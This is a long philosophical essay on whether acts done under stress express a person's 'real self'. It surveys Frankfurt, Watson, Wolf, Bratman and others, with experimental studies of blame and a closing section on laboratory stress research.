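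Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue against wholeheartedness as an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. Their argument also makes wholeheartedness less attractive as a test of which attitudes are a person's own. A nurse who is devoted to her patients and disgusted by the staffing has good reason to feel torn, and it would be odd if she could speak for herself only after one of those feelings had gone.

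### What a person cannot help caring about

In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) shifted attention from what people decide to what they care about. He wrote, in a passage Szabat quotes, that what a person cares about is "far more germane to the character of his will" than his choices are. A person's choice may show only what he intends his will to be.

Some cares leave a person unable to act against them, which Frankfurt called volitional necessity. Suppose a patient's heart had stopped just as the ward manager asked about the chart. The nurse might have found it unthinkable to leave. Nothing would have physically prevented her from going, but she could not have brought herself to go, and she would not have wanted to be able to. Frankfurt (2005) described both love and reason as sources of motivation and as strict limits on what a person can do.

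*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* explains the role of volitional necessity in Frankfurt's account. This necessity comes both from the person, who imposes it on herself, and from the thing she cares about, and someone who escapes it betrays herself. Her decision to identify with a desire is genuine and effective only if she has cares that bind her in this way, but she can care about something without having decided to. Frankfurt also argued that people who discovered no limits to what they could care about would decide arbitrarily, and that their wills would be too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects that argument and holds that a person's cares can be autonomous even if she could have given them up.

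Frankfurt's appeal to what a person cares about comes nearest, of his replies, to explaining authority. A care is part of what makes someone the particular person she is, so it is not just one more competing desire. But an addict, like a devoted nurse, is unable to act against something in herself. To distinguish the two, Frankfurt has to add that the nurse endorses what binds her and the unwilling addict does not. Endorsement is itself a higher-order attitude, so Watson's question about what gives such attitudes their authority applies to it too.

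Caring also has to last for some time. A person can want a cigarette for half a minute, but someone who lost interest in her patients after half a minute never cared about them. If Frankfurt's view favours the lasting self anywhere, it does so here. But cares can change, and *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* allows that what binds a person at one time may not bind her later. Cares also don't have to be calm. The nurse's attachment to her work may have prompted the phone call, but it may equally have prompted the shouting, if she was enraged that patients had gone without attention because the ward was two people short.

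Frankfurt is not the only philosopher with this problem. Watson held that a person's values speak for her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Velleman turned Watson's own objection on him by asking why a person's judgements of value should be taken to be who she is. Someone can ask the same question about whichever part of the mind a philosopher picks out. Frankfurt's successive answers at least make clear that he favoured an answer on which a desire is the person's own if she is not at odds with herself over it, a condition she can meet even in a very bad mood.

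### Where the harmony came from

A person may be in complete harmony with herself because something or someone made her so. The simplest case is the willing addict. Frankfurt held that this addict's desire for the drug is effective both because he is addicted and because he endorses the desire. Rostbøll imagines that the addict has unknowingly adapted his endorsement to a craving he could not resist, and sincerely believes that he takes the drug only because he really wants to. The endorsement is then no longer independent of the addiction, which produced it, so it is harder to maintain, as Frankfurt did, that something besides the addiction makes the desire effective.

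The political theorist Jon Elster used the phrase "sour grapes" to describe how people unconsciously trim their preferences to fit what is available. He treated addiction separately because he thought the nature of the drug explains more than any general tendency of the mind. Rostbøll prefers to apply five tests from the philosopher Richard Double. The first four are whether the addict knows his own mind, is willing to evaluate his desires critically, is intelligent enough to notice contradictions, and can control his mental states. The last is whether a single agent passes all the others. An addict fails on intelligence if he knows that the drug will shorten his life, wants a long life more than he wants the drug, and still concludes that he endorses his addiction. Rostbøll says that harmony among an addict's desires cannot by itself show whether he is actively endorsing something unavoidable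 or passively adjusting to it, but he does not say that every willing addict is unfree.

Watson raised a similar problem about whole societies. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions citizens from birth to enjoy the lives it has planned for them, yet their second-order volitions might be perfectly effective. Watson thought brainwashing and indoctrination needed a different account from compulsive desires, and admitted that his own theory had not provided one.

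Derk Pereboom used such cases to argue that no one is responsible if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his four cases. In each, a man commits a murder while meeting the psychological conditions that compatibilists think are enough for responsibility.

- Manipulators stimulate the man's brain directly and produce each of his decisions from moment to moment.
- Manipulators program his psychology long in advance, and he then lives an apparently normal life until the day of the murder.
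- His upbringing indoctrinates him strongly from early childhood.
- He grows up normally in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom holds that the man whose brain the manipulators stimulate is clearly not responsible. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so the man who grew up normally is not responsible either. He concludes that none of the four is responsible, because the causes of their actions trace back to conditions beyond their control.

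Some compatibilists reply that manipulation differs from an ordinary history. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* calls this a "soft-line" reply. It holds that some manipulated people are responsible and others are not, because the others fail some further condition. That condition might concern the past. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and some philosophers think that responsibility similarly depends on how someone acquired her desires, as well as on how they now fit together.

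In a 2002 reply to critics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and held that this person would then be responsible for what the character led her to do. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's deliberate designs.

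This reply is easiest to believe once the manipulator has finished and gone away. If a woman wakes up with an implanted character, lives with it for ten years and makes friends who have never known her otherwise, those friends would be right to think that they know *her*. The reply is much harder to believe when manipulators produce every decision as it comes, because it is then doubtful that she has a character for the decisions to come from. Bratman, whose theory ties a person's identity to plans that extend through time, can say that sudden manipulation breaks those ties, but he has less to say against a manipulator who programs the plans in at birth.

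A person's history also affects how others feel about blaming her, whatever they think of the theory. In 1987 Watson discussed Robert Harris, who had murdered two boys with extreme callousness. Watson quoted a newspaper's description of the crime, then an article about Harris's life, which had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty, youth detention and prison. Watson was careful not to suggest that this past had made Harris incapable of responsible action, but he observed that knowing about it gives people reason to be ambivalent about blaming him. Harris's history therefore matters seriously to blame, but it is much less clear that it makes the murders any less his own, since it explains how he became someone who would commit them.

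The claim that the nurse was wholeheartedly angry, but that the anger wasn't hers because exhaustion produced it, relies on a historical condition, one about how the anger arose. Frankfurt rejected conditions of this kind, perhaps wrongly. But her wish to have the job back also has causes, including a night's sleep and possibly the need to pay rent. A defender of the condition would have to explain why the wish can be hers despite these causes if the anger can't be hers because of exhaustion.

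### JoJo and the condition of sanity

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, proposed a way to take a terrible upbringing into account without requiring people to have created themselves. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who spends his childhood at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. No one coerces him, and on reflection he wholly wants to have the desires that move him and to be this sort of person.

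JoJo meets every condition that Frankfurt set for acting of one's own free will. Wolf nevertheless found it "dubious at best" that he is responsible for what he does, because it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently. Other people did not choose their upbringings either, but Wolf argued that JoJo's left him unable to tell right from wrong. On her view, people are responsible only if their desires govern their actions, their "deep self" (Wolf's term for the real self) governs their desires, and their deep self is sane. She took her definition of sanity from criminal law, where it includes knowing whether what one is doing is right or wrong. She also partly excused many slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists, because she thought they could not help having the mistaken values their societies had given them.

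Wolf's condition limits responsibility but does not affect whether an action is attributable to the person. JoJo's cruelty still expresses his deep self about as completely as conduct can. Likewise, if exhaustion had left the nurse temporarily unable to see that her patients would suffer when she walked out, she might have an excuse of Wolf's kind, even though she left wholeheartedly.

### Experiments on JoJo

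Wolf expected her readers to agree that JoJo is not responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that their students agreed only after considerable coaching. The students agreed when their teachers stressed JoJo's isolation, but went back to assigning blame when the example became someone like Uday Hussein, the son of Saddam Hussein. Because this evidence was anecdotal, Faraci and Shoemaker surveyed students at Bowling Green State University. Each read one of three stories and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 meaning "somewhat".

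In the control story, JoJo is a cruel dictator and the students learn nothing about his childhood. A second story follows Wolf's closely, but adds that the country is entirely cut off from the outside world and omits her description of JoJo's power as "crazy". In the third story, JoJo has the same childhood but spends a year in a developed country at 21. He sees that leaders there treat their subjects with respect, then goes home and behaves just as his father did.

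Students blamed the JoJo of Wolf's story less than they blamed the control (p = .023), but they still blamed him a good deal, and none chose the lowest rating. The year abroad made no significant difference. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected blame to rise once JoJo knew there were other ways to rule. They suggested that such deep ignorance might survive a year abroad, and that students might think JoJo partly at fault for his ignorance. Both suggestions are plausible, but they made them after seeing the results. With only 30 students for each story, the survey could also have missed a modest difference, as they suspected.

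The follow-up study *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) used larger groups and a less exotic character named Tom, a white man who is a committed racist. In some versions, Tom grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect everyone equally, and became a racist as an adult. In others, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where he learned racism as a child and later embraced it. At 25, he moves to another town and sees a black man who has fallen. He either spits on the man, in keeping with his beliefs, or goes against them and helps him up.

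| Story | Rating | People | Mean (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoJo, childhood not described | Blame | 30 | 5.8 |
| JoJo, raised by his father in isolation | Blame | 30 | 4.77 |
| JoJo, raised in isolation, then a year abroad | Blame | 30 | 4.93 |
| Tom, taught respect, spits | Blame | 84 | 6.68 |
| Tom, taught racism, spits | Blame | 84 | 5.40 |
| Tom, taught respect, helps | Praise | 85 | 4.28 |
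| Tom, taught racism, helps | Praise | 83 | 5.40 |

A racist upbringing made Tom seem less blameworthy for spitting and more praiseworthy for helping. Both effects were sizeable (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, was 1.01 for blame and 0.65 for praise). Faraci and Shoemaker explain them by how hard it is for someone with that childhood to see what is right. They compare him to a person who has always been taught that the duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. Nobody is surprised if he fails to see the rabbit, and people are impressed if he sees it.

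The two Toms who spit are equally committed to their racism as adults, so their deep selves, as described in the stories, are the same. Yet participants blamed one much less. If they took the stories at face value, they were judging responsibility by something other than whether the act expressed the real self. Faraci and Shoemaker concede that some participants may have imagined a difference in the deep selves. Their later paper, *Good Selves, True Selves*, took up the theory that people presume others to be good deep down. According to Daigle and Demaree-Cotton in *Blame Mitigation*, many philosophers once took reduced blame in such cases as evidence for theories based on moral competence, but recent experiments have led some to favour deep-self theories.

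Ratings like these cannot show that Wolf was wrong about JoJo, since most people could be mistaken about who deserves blame. But they weaken her case, because it relied on a reaction she assumed her readers would share. Wolf's deep-self view also makes responsibility all or nothing, but the students used the middle of the scale, so Faraci and Shoemaker suggested that an act may be someone's own to a greater or lesser degree. That would make sense of the common remark that a decision was not *fully* a person's own, but it would not establish that stress lowers the degree.

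The remaining disagreement with Wolf is smaller than it looks. In *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence*, Shoemaker (2018) argues against philosophers who think someone with no capacity to grasp moral norms can be morally responsible. He and Wolf agree that this capacity matters, but they differ over whether JoJo lacks it or has merely never learned that cruelty is wrong.

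## The self that is calm and plans ahead

JoJo might sign a death warrant calmly or shout the order in a rage. Both acts could be equally his under Frankfurt's 1971 conditions and under Wolf's. Neither philosopher asked whether a person is calm when he acts, has thought the matter over, or will want the same thing next year. People who say that the nurse's outburst was "not her" are often appealing to a considered self, which is the real self understood as what a person wants when calm, after deliberation and over the long run. A good part of that idea's history comes from Frankfurt's critics.

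### Butler's cool hour and Hume's calm passions

In 1726 the clergyman Joseph Butler published sermons he had preached at a chapel for London lawyers. In one, he said that when people "sit down in a cool hour" they cannot justify any pursuit to themselves, including virtue, until they are convinced that it will make them happy or at least not unhappy. Butler wanted to reassure his congregation that virtue passes this test, not to claim that a person's real self comes out in cool hours.

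Butler came closer to the modern debate when he separated a motive's authority from its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy* distinguishes three things he meant by "nature": any motive a person has, her strongest motive, and the motive entitled to govern the others. Butler gave that entitlement to conscience. He compared a person to a state with a constitution, in which a usurper can hold all the power without any right to it. Conscience examines a person's other motives and approves of some of them, which resembles Frankfurt's account. But for Butler, its authority comes from its place in a human nature organized towards certain ends, and interpreters disagree about whether his argument needs the premise that God designed people for virtue. On either reading, the authority does not come from calmness. Butler also preached on King David, who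 calmly arranged a murder after committing adultery and then lived for most of a year without apparent remorse.

David Hume thought that philosophers had misdescribed the conflict between reason and passion. He argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so only another passion can hold a passion back. Some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On his view, someone who says that her reason overcame her temper is unknowingly describing a calm desire that overcame a violent one. Hume said that even resentment can be calm. He called the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind" and counted it a virtue, though one that nobody always has, but he didn't claim that the calm passions are more truly the person's own.

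Hume also explained why some passions are calm, and his explanation makes calm a poor guide to who someone is. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, he observed that the same good arouses a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. A passion can also be calm because it has governed someone for so long that nothing in her resists it any more. That kind of calm is a sign of the passion's strength and of something settled about her, but calm that comes only from distance is not. The nurse resigned with the ward manager standing in front of her, and by seven the next morning they were speaking by telephone, which may explain some of her calm. Distance doesn't reliably calm people, either. Hume quoted La Rochefoucauld's remark that absence destroys weak passions and increases strong ones, as wind puts out a candle and fans a fire.

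### Watson on valuing and desiring

Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires competing with the rest, and in the same paper he offers his own theory. He starts from an ambiguity in the phrase "what a person most wants", which can mean what she desires most strongly or what she values most. If these differ and she acts on the strongest desire, she acts on purpose, but her own will prevents her from getting what she most values.

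To explain how valuing could differ from desiring, he compared two accounts of what reason contributes to a decision. Both can use the formula for expected desirability from decision theory:

D(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

Here D(a) is the desirability of an action a, s ranges over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of each outcome if the person does a, and V(s) is the value she gives it. On Hume's account, reason estimates the probabilities and calculates the sum, but does not help determine V. Plato held that reason also determines V, and that to judge a thing good is already to want it. Watson took only two claims from Plato, that judgements of value can move people to act and that appetites and passions can move them independently of those judgements.

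A person often wants something more than she thinks it is worth, and more rarely she wants something in which she sees no worth at all. Watson imagined a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

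Urges like these are over in a moment, but Watson thought that a person could also disown lasting desires. He described a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. They are persistent and not at all mysterious, but he does not regard them as even a slight reason to do anything, and if he abstains for life he will think he has lost nothing. A man who chooses celibacy after weighing it against other ways of living thinks that sex has some value and gives it up for something he values more, so for him abstaining is a loss. The first man's desires make him uncomfortable, but this gives him a reason only to get rid of them, and a cold shower or a tranquillizer would do that as well as satisfying them.

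Valuing and desiring differ in the source of a want, though the object may be the same. One person may want to eat because she is hungry, and another because she wants to keep up her strength. Watson did not regard appetite as bad in itself. People value meals and sex largely because they have appetites for them, and most would feel they had lost something if flavourless capsules removed their hunger.

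Wants can also come from upbringing, and these can closely resemble values. A woman may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family even though she no longer thinks she ought to stay near them. Watson held that her reluctance is then as independent of her judgement as hunger is. The nurse's colleague, who planned for months to move back near her parents, may have acted from a want of this kind. If so, Watson's theory leads to the same conclusion about her courteous letter of resignation as Frankfurt's did.

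Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The first consists of the considerations that lead her to judge what is best to do, all things considered, and the second consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two must overlap a good deal, since nobody would believe that she valued something if it never moved her in suitable circumstances. She is a free agent to the extent that she can turn her values into action. A kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because his desire to steal operates more or less independently of his values, and they would be unfree even if the desire arose at random. Watson remarked that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less", and that only God would be free without qualification.

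These values make up a person's standpoint. She can reject some of them only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all, she would have no point of view left from which to do so. Watson uses this to explain why her values should represent her when her desires do not.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admitted that it is something of a fiction to say that most people have a worked-out plan for life, but he thought that everyone has some long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend. The self he describes is calm, looks to the long term and can give reasons. It has every feature of the considered self except Frankfurt's higher-order desires, which Watson thought secondary.

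Watson needs the cool moment because some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, and she may later regret having let them influence her. Drink and drugs can have the same effect even when no particular desire is responsible. If whatever seemed best to her at the time counted as her value, an act done under such an influence could never conflict with her values. Walking out may have seemed right to the nurse that night, but Watson can deny that this was her considered view if she would not have said so on a quiet afternoon.

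But the nurse has to be calm only when she states her values, not when she acts on them. Suppose she has often told friends, calmly, that a decent person should refuse to work on a ward too short of staff to be safe. Her furious resignation then carries out one of her values, and her years of calmly putting up with the staffing look more like the lapse. Watson allowed in a footnote that most emotions, including resentment, differ from lust because they involve beliefs and some sort of valuing. Her anger may therefore have included a sound judgement about the ward.

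It is also unclear why the definition requires calm. Calm may only be a good condition for finding out what a person values, in which case she could also find out in other ways, including in a temper. Or calm may be part of what makes something her value, as the definition's wording suggests. Then her calm opinions have an authority that her heated ones lack, and Watson has to explain where it comes from. His remark that nobody can abandon every standpoint at once does not explain this, because an angry person has a standpoint too.

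### Reasoning that need not be calm

In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), Eleonore Stump kept Frankfurt's hierarchy and added the intellect to it. She borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the idea that people will something only if their intellect presents it, under some description, as the good to pursue. In her account, people have a second-order volition in favour of a first-order desire only if their own reasoning, at that time, has represented being moved by that desire as good.

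Stump's notion of reasoning is much less demanding than deliberation, so it links Frankfurt's account to the considered self less closely than it seems to. The reasoning can be hasty, ill-informed or invalid. It can even be unconscious, so long as the person would offer it if asked to explain herself. A nurse who takes two seconds to conclude that the hospital treats its staff like dirt, and that she is therefore leaving, has reasoned enough for Stump. Stump praised Watson for bringing the intellect into the theory, but thought it a mistake to count only a person's rational principles and ends.

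Even this modest requirement shortens the regress of higher and higher desires. Stump argued that a person who asks whether he ought to want his second-order desire can only review the reasons for and against the original act, so nothing new appears at the third level. She made an exception for desires that are slow to catch up with a change of mind. For example, a man who has left the Southern Baptists and joined a sailing club enjoys a beer after the race, but still has a wish, left over from childhood, to be someone who doesn't want one. If he wants to be rid of that wish, he has a genuine third-order desire. If he returned to his old religion, he would change his mind about drinking without needing to form a fourth-order desire.

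Stump also used the requirement against Irving Thalberg, who had asked why anyone should identify people with their higher-order desires when psychologists since Freud have found the savage and irrational parts of the mind to be at least as important. She answered with a variation on the biblical story of Tamar, whose half-brother Amnon rapes her. In Stump's version, Tamar bears a son who grows up to look exactly like Amnon. She loves the boy but is also revolted by him, and one bad day she hits him when he comes running to her. Afterwards she may think that she lost control of herself, since she loves her son, or she may think that the sad truth is that she hates him. She feels the same revulsion in both cases, but it represents who she is only in the second, because there she has assented to it.

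Tamar's position is close to the nurse's on the morning after, and both face the same difficulty. By deciding what to make of the blow, Tamar settles how she now stands towards her son, which will matter a great deal to him. It is harder to see how her decision could settle where she stood when she hit him.

Stump addressed one gap left by Frankfurt's three addicts. She described a lecturer who wants to teach his class but stays in his room because a black cat is asleep on the lintel above the door. He struggles with his superstition and loses, so his will is not free in Frankfurt's sense. Most people would still blame him for missing the class, and Stump agreed that he is responsible, because the only obstacle is one of his own desires. On this view, the nurse is still to blame for shouting even if she was appalled to hear herself do it.

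### Bratman's plans and policies

Stump's requirement concerns a single moment. The idea that the self extends through time comes mainly from Michael Bratman. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) named three core features of adult human agency: people reflect on what moves them, make plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin projects and later finish them.

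Plans matter because they settle questions. Once the nurse's colleague has decided to move nearer her parents, she stops asking whether to go and works out how. She looks for posts in that area and doesn't consider a two-year course at her present hospital. A policy settles questions for a whole class of situations. Bratman was most interested in what he called self-governing policies, which fix how much weight a person gives to various considerations when she deliberates. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge.

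Bratman accepted that a desire gains no authority merely from being about another desire. A reviewer of his essay collection *Structures of Agency*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his alternative. Someone who remembers a childhood holiday remembers it as something that happened to her, so the memory refers back to the same person. An intention to do something next week refers forward to the person who will do it. On theories of identity that descend from John Locke, such connections help to make someone the same person over many years. Beliefs and desires can last just as long, but they do not need to refer across time to function. Bratman argued that because self-governing policies are especially important to connecting a person's life over time, she is in control of what she does when those policies control it.

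The reviewer was not sure that the policies would work as Bratman described. A policy of ignoring one's desire for revenge should rule out reasoning "I want revenge, so I'll do this". Bratman thought it would also rule out reasoning "revenge is justified, so I'll do this". But the second kind of reasoning doesn't mention a desire, and an angry person is more likely to reason that way.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman asked what it takes to govern oneself over time as well as at each moment. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. He thinks both causes worthwhile and can't rank them, so each decision rests on something he really values, and each time he governs himself. But switching breaks the connections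 between earlier and later intentions that planning normally provides, so over the whole period he is less self-governing than if he had kept to his first decision. Some continuity may survive at a higher level, as when a law student gives up criminal law for another branch but carries on with the degree.

To explain why these connections matter, Bratman compared one person at different times with several people who act together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly because the other intends it too, and each fits the details of her plan to the other's. Similarly, someone who decides at noon how to answer a difficult question at an evening interview expects to still have that intention in the evening and to act on it. When she answers, she sees herself as carrying out her earlier decision. Unlike some philosophers, Bratman didn't think of this as a bargain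 between an earlier and a later self, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it.

Bratman's theory supports the idea of a lasting self, but not quite in the way the nurse needs. Her resignation disrupted plans she had made, and her phone call resumed them, so the call helps her govern her life over time. Yet Sartre's young man governs himself at both moments, and his change of mind doesn't make either decision less his. The theory also favours what a person has already decided, whatever her mood when she decided it. If the nurse had angrily resolved in January to leave by the summer, and in June had calmly lost interest in going, Bratman's reasons for continuity would count in favour of the January decision.

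Planning ahead also does not entitle a person to overpower herself later. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and knows what their song will do to him, so he has himself bound to the mast. This is a sensible way to manage himself, but Bratman denies that he governs himself throughout the voyage. Self-government over time requires self-government at each relevant point, and the ropes determine what Ulysses does while the sirens sing.

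### Higher-order, calm, lasting and deliberated

Philosophers often agree about which influences stop people from governing themselves but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes this even about brainwashing and addiction, their favourite examples. One reason for such disagreement is that Frankfurt, Hume, Watson and Bratman were describing different properties of a motive. A desire may be higher-order, calm (it comes with little agitation), lasting, or deliberated (the person reached it by thinking about reasons). For any two of these properties, a desire can have either one without the other.

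| Pair | Has only the first property | Has only the second property |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order and calm | The nurse's wish, while shouting, that her anger should move her | A quiet liking for tea, about which the drinker has no further wish |
| Higher-order and lasting | The same wish, if it has gone by morning | The sexual desire of the man who thinks it the devil's work |
| Higher-order and deliberated | A rescuer's unreflective wish that concern for a drowning child should move him | A choice of pension, after a week spent comparing pensions |
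| Calm and lasting | A passing fancy for a pear | A father's hatred of the driver who killed his daughter, still violent after thirty years |
| Calm and deliberated | A mother's quiet affection for her children, which she has never had to reason about | A terrified guest's decision about which staircase to take out of a burning hotel |
| Lasting and deliberated | A reluctance to leave home that survives from childhood | A careful choice of career, abandoned the next day |

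The estranged man shows that a person can disown a desire he has had for decades. If a desire represented him better the longer it lasted, his sexual desire would represent him better than a religious conviction he acquired last year.

A man sees a child fall into a canal and jumps in before he has thought about it. He is frightened but fully committed to what he is doing. Few people would say the rescue was less his own because he was not calm and did not deliberate. Frankfurt can count it as the man's own if the man wanted his concern for the child to move him, a desire he could have had without noticing it. Watson can count it too, if the man would say on an ordinary day that children's lives matter more than staying dry. Watson's theory therefore requires that the man's values would survive calm reflection, but he need not reflect on them before he jumps.

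In most lives the four properties tend to go together, which is probably why people confuse them. A conviction held for twenty years is usually one that a person has thought about, can state calmly, and wants to act on. So if the nurse has long wanted to be patient with her colleagues, that is some evidence about where she stood on the night she shouted at one of them. This evidence is weakest when there is independent reason to think the four properties no longer go together, as when a woman who has been patient for twenty years suddenly refuses to be patient any longer.

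### Huckleberry Finn

Someone might still prefer the calm self, thinking it wiser. Philosophers often test this thought on an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him, and he decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in the canoe to do it and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't bring himself to, and says the man is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do right.

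Huck's considered judgement is much worse than his impulse, though he reached it by thinking and it rests on a principle he could state and defend. On a simple reading of Watson's theory, the wish to protect Jim overrides Huck's values in much the way a kleptomaniac's desire to steal overrides his. Frankfurt's test gives the same result if Huck really wanted his conscience to win. Yet many readers feel that Huck's lie shows who he really is.

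Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use Huck's case to argue for a whole-self view. On this view, praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act fit with the rest of the person's beliefs and desires. Arpaly and Schroeder do not treat any one part of the mind, such as judgement or higher-order desire, as the real self. Huck's protectiveness fits with much else about him. He enjoys Jim's company, notices when Jim is hurt, and has already humbled himself to apologize for a cruel trick. So he deserves credit for the lie, although he thinks he doesn't.

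This view explains why it matters whether the nurse who said "That wasn't me" had resented the staffing for a year or was merely exhausted. An outburst that grew out of long resentment fits with much more of what is in her mind than one caused only by lack of sleep. The view also allows an act to be more or less a person's own. But it is less decisive about Huck than it first appears, because his belief about slavery also fits with what he has learned about property, law and hell. And it would count the estranged man's sexual desire as partly his, however firmly he rejects it, if the desire was connected to his memories, affections and shame.

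Chandra Sripada holds that a person's self consists of her cares, and that an act expresses her self when it expresses what she cares about. Frankfurt also came to treat cares as central, but he still required the person to endorse what bound her. A view based on cares alone does not require endorsement, so it can apply to small children, who care about people long before they have any view about their own desires, and to someone with advanced dementia, who may still care about a husband or wife after she has lost the ability to plan. Huck cares about Jim, whatever he believes about property. If the nurse's care for her patients prompted both the outburst and the phone call, both decisions are hers even though they conflict. But cares can conflict too. Huck also cares about not being wicked, and when he can act on only one of these cares, we cannot determine from the theory alone which one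 represents him.

The reaction to Huck may depend partly on approval of what he did. A boy raised by abolitionists might sincerely believe that he ought to hide a runaway, yet give the man away when two armed men question him, out of a deference to such men that he has never shaken off. Few readers would be quick to say that the betrayal, rather than the belief, showed the real boy. If the two cases are alike in structure, readers are ready to find the real Huck in his impulse partly because the impulse was good. Huck's case is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that calm judgement is wiser than against the claim that it is more the person's own.

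### What Watson and Bratman can reply

Watson's theory offers a better answer to Huck's case than the simple reading suggests. Huck's horror of helping a runaway may be a leftover from his upbringing rather than his own judgement, like the recoil from divorce in Watson's earlier example. But the man who recoils from divorce no longer believes what he was taught, while Huck still finds a justification for returning Jim convincing. The reply works only if Huck would stop finding it convincing in a moment free of self-deception, and nothing in the novel guarantees that he would.

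A different difficulty led Watson to concede in 1987 that people can fully embrace a course of action that they do not judge best. For example, a father of three who races motorcycles may admit that he ought to sell his bike, and be unable to defend keeping it to his wife or to himself, yet go on racing wholeheartedly and without regret. Nothing distorts his judgement, and he is as calm about his enthusiasm as he is about the case against it. It would be strange to describe him as a victim of his own will. Stump saw in Watson's change of mind her own objection, that he had required too much rationality of the part of the self that represents the person.

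Watson could reply that the father does value racing after all. That reply is natural, but values would then no longer be only the ends a person is prepared to defend, and the appeal to a cool moment would lose most of its purpose. By the same reasoning, the nurse could have valued walking out. Watson could instead narrow the theory so that it explains when people govern themselves by their judgement and leaves open what else belongs to them. Huck's lie and the father's racing would then be fully theirs, though not examples of self-government by judgement. This position is coherent, but anyone who adopts it has to give up the inference from "she acted against her considered judgement" to "it wasn't really her".

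Bratman never equated valuing something with judging it best, so his theory can more easily account for the father who races motorcycles. On this theory, the father values racing if he has a policy of giving it weight when he decides how to spend his weekends. Sartre's young man can likewise commit himself to one cause without believing that it is better than the other. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agreed that valuing can go beyond a person's beliefs about what is good, but asked how it could rationally go against them. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more, objectively, than her own child's, and still rationally value her own child's welfare more. If valuing is a policy about weights, it isn't clear how her policy, or the father's, can be rational given what each of them believes.

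Huck is a harder case for Bratman, at least at first. When he lies to the armed men, he has no policy of putting friendship before property, and his only settled plan is to give Jim up. He acquires something like a policy a few minutes later. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over, concludes that there is no use in learning to do right, and resolves from then on to do whatever comes handiest at the time, which amounts to a rule against deliberating. After that, Bratman can say that Huck governs himself when he ignores his conscience, but he cannot easily say the same of the earlier lie. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues against Bratman that there may be autonomous agency without self-governing policies. If that is right, Huck may already have been acting for himself when he lied.

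## What stress does to choice

People who trust the calm self over the stressed one usually expect someone under pressure to grab whatever is nearest, take foolish risks and fall back on habit. If they are right, there is a practical reason to doubt the nurse's resignation, whichever theory of the self is correct. Psychologists have tested these expectations by putting some volunteers under stress and comparing their choices with those of unstressed volunteers. The effects are mostly smaller and less consistent than people expect.

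### How a laboratory produces stress

The best-known method for causing stress in experiments is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues published in 1993. A volunteer gives a speech, usually as a candidate in a mock job interview, and then does mental arithmetic aloud, in front of a panel that offers no encouragement throughout. Steiner (2025), in *The Impact of Acute Stress on Learning*, notes that the two tasks do not reliably cause stress by themselves, so the test depends on the volunteer being judged by the panel.

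Haushofer, Cornelisse and colleagues (2013), in *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice*, used a group stress test with 142 male students in Zürich. Each man in the stress group explained on camera why he was the right person for a job, while a man and a woman in white coats interrupted him with scripted questions. He then counted backwards in sixteens from a four-digit number, starting again whenever he made a mistake. He never knew when his turn would come. The men in the control group explained why a friend would suit a job, all talking at once so nobody could follow what any of them said. They had to think and speak about as much as the stress group, but nobody was judging them.

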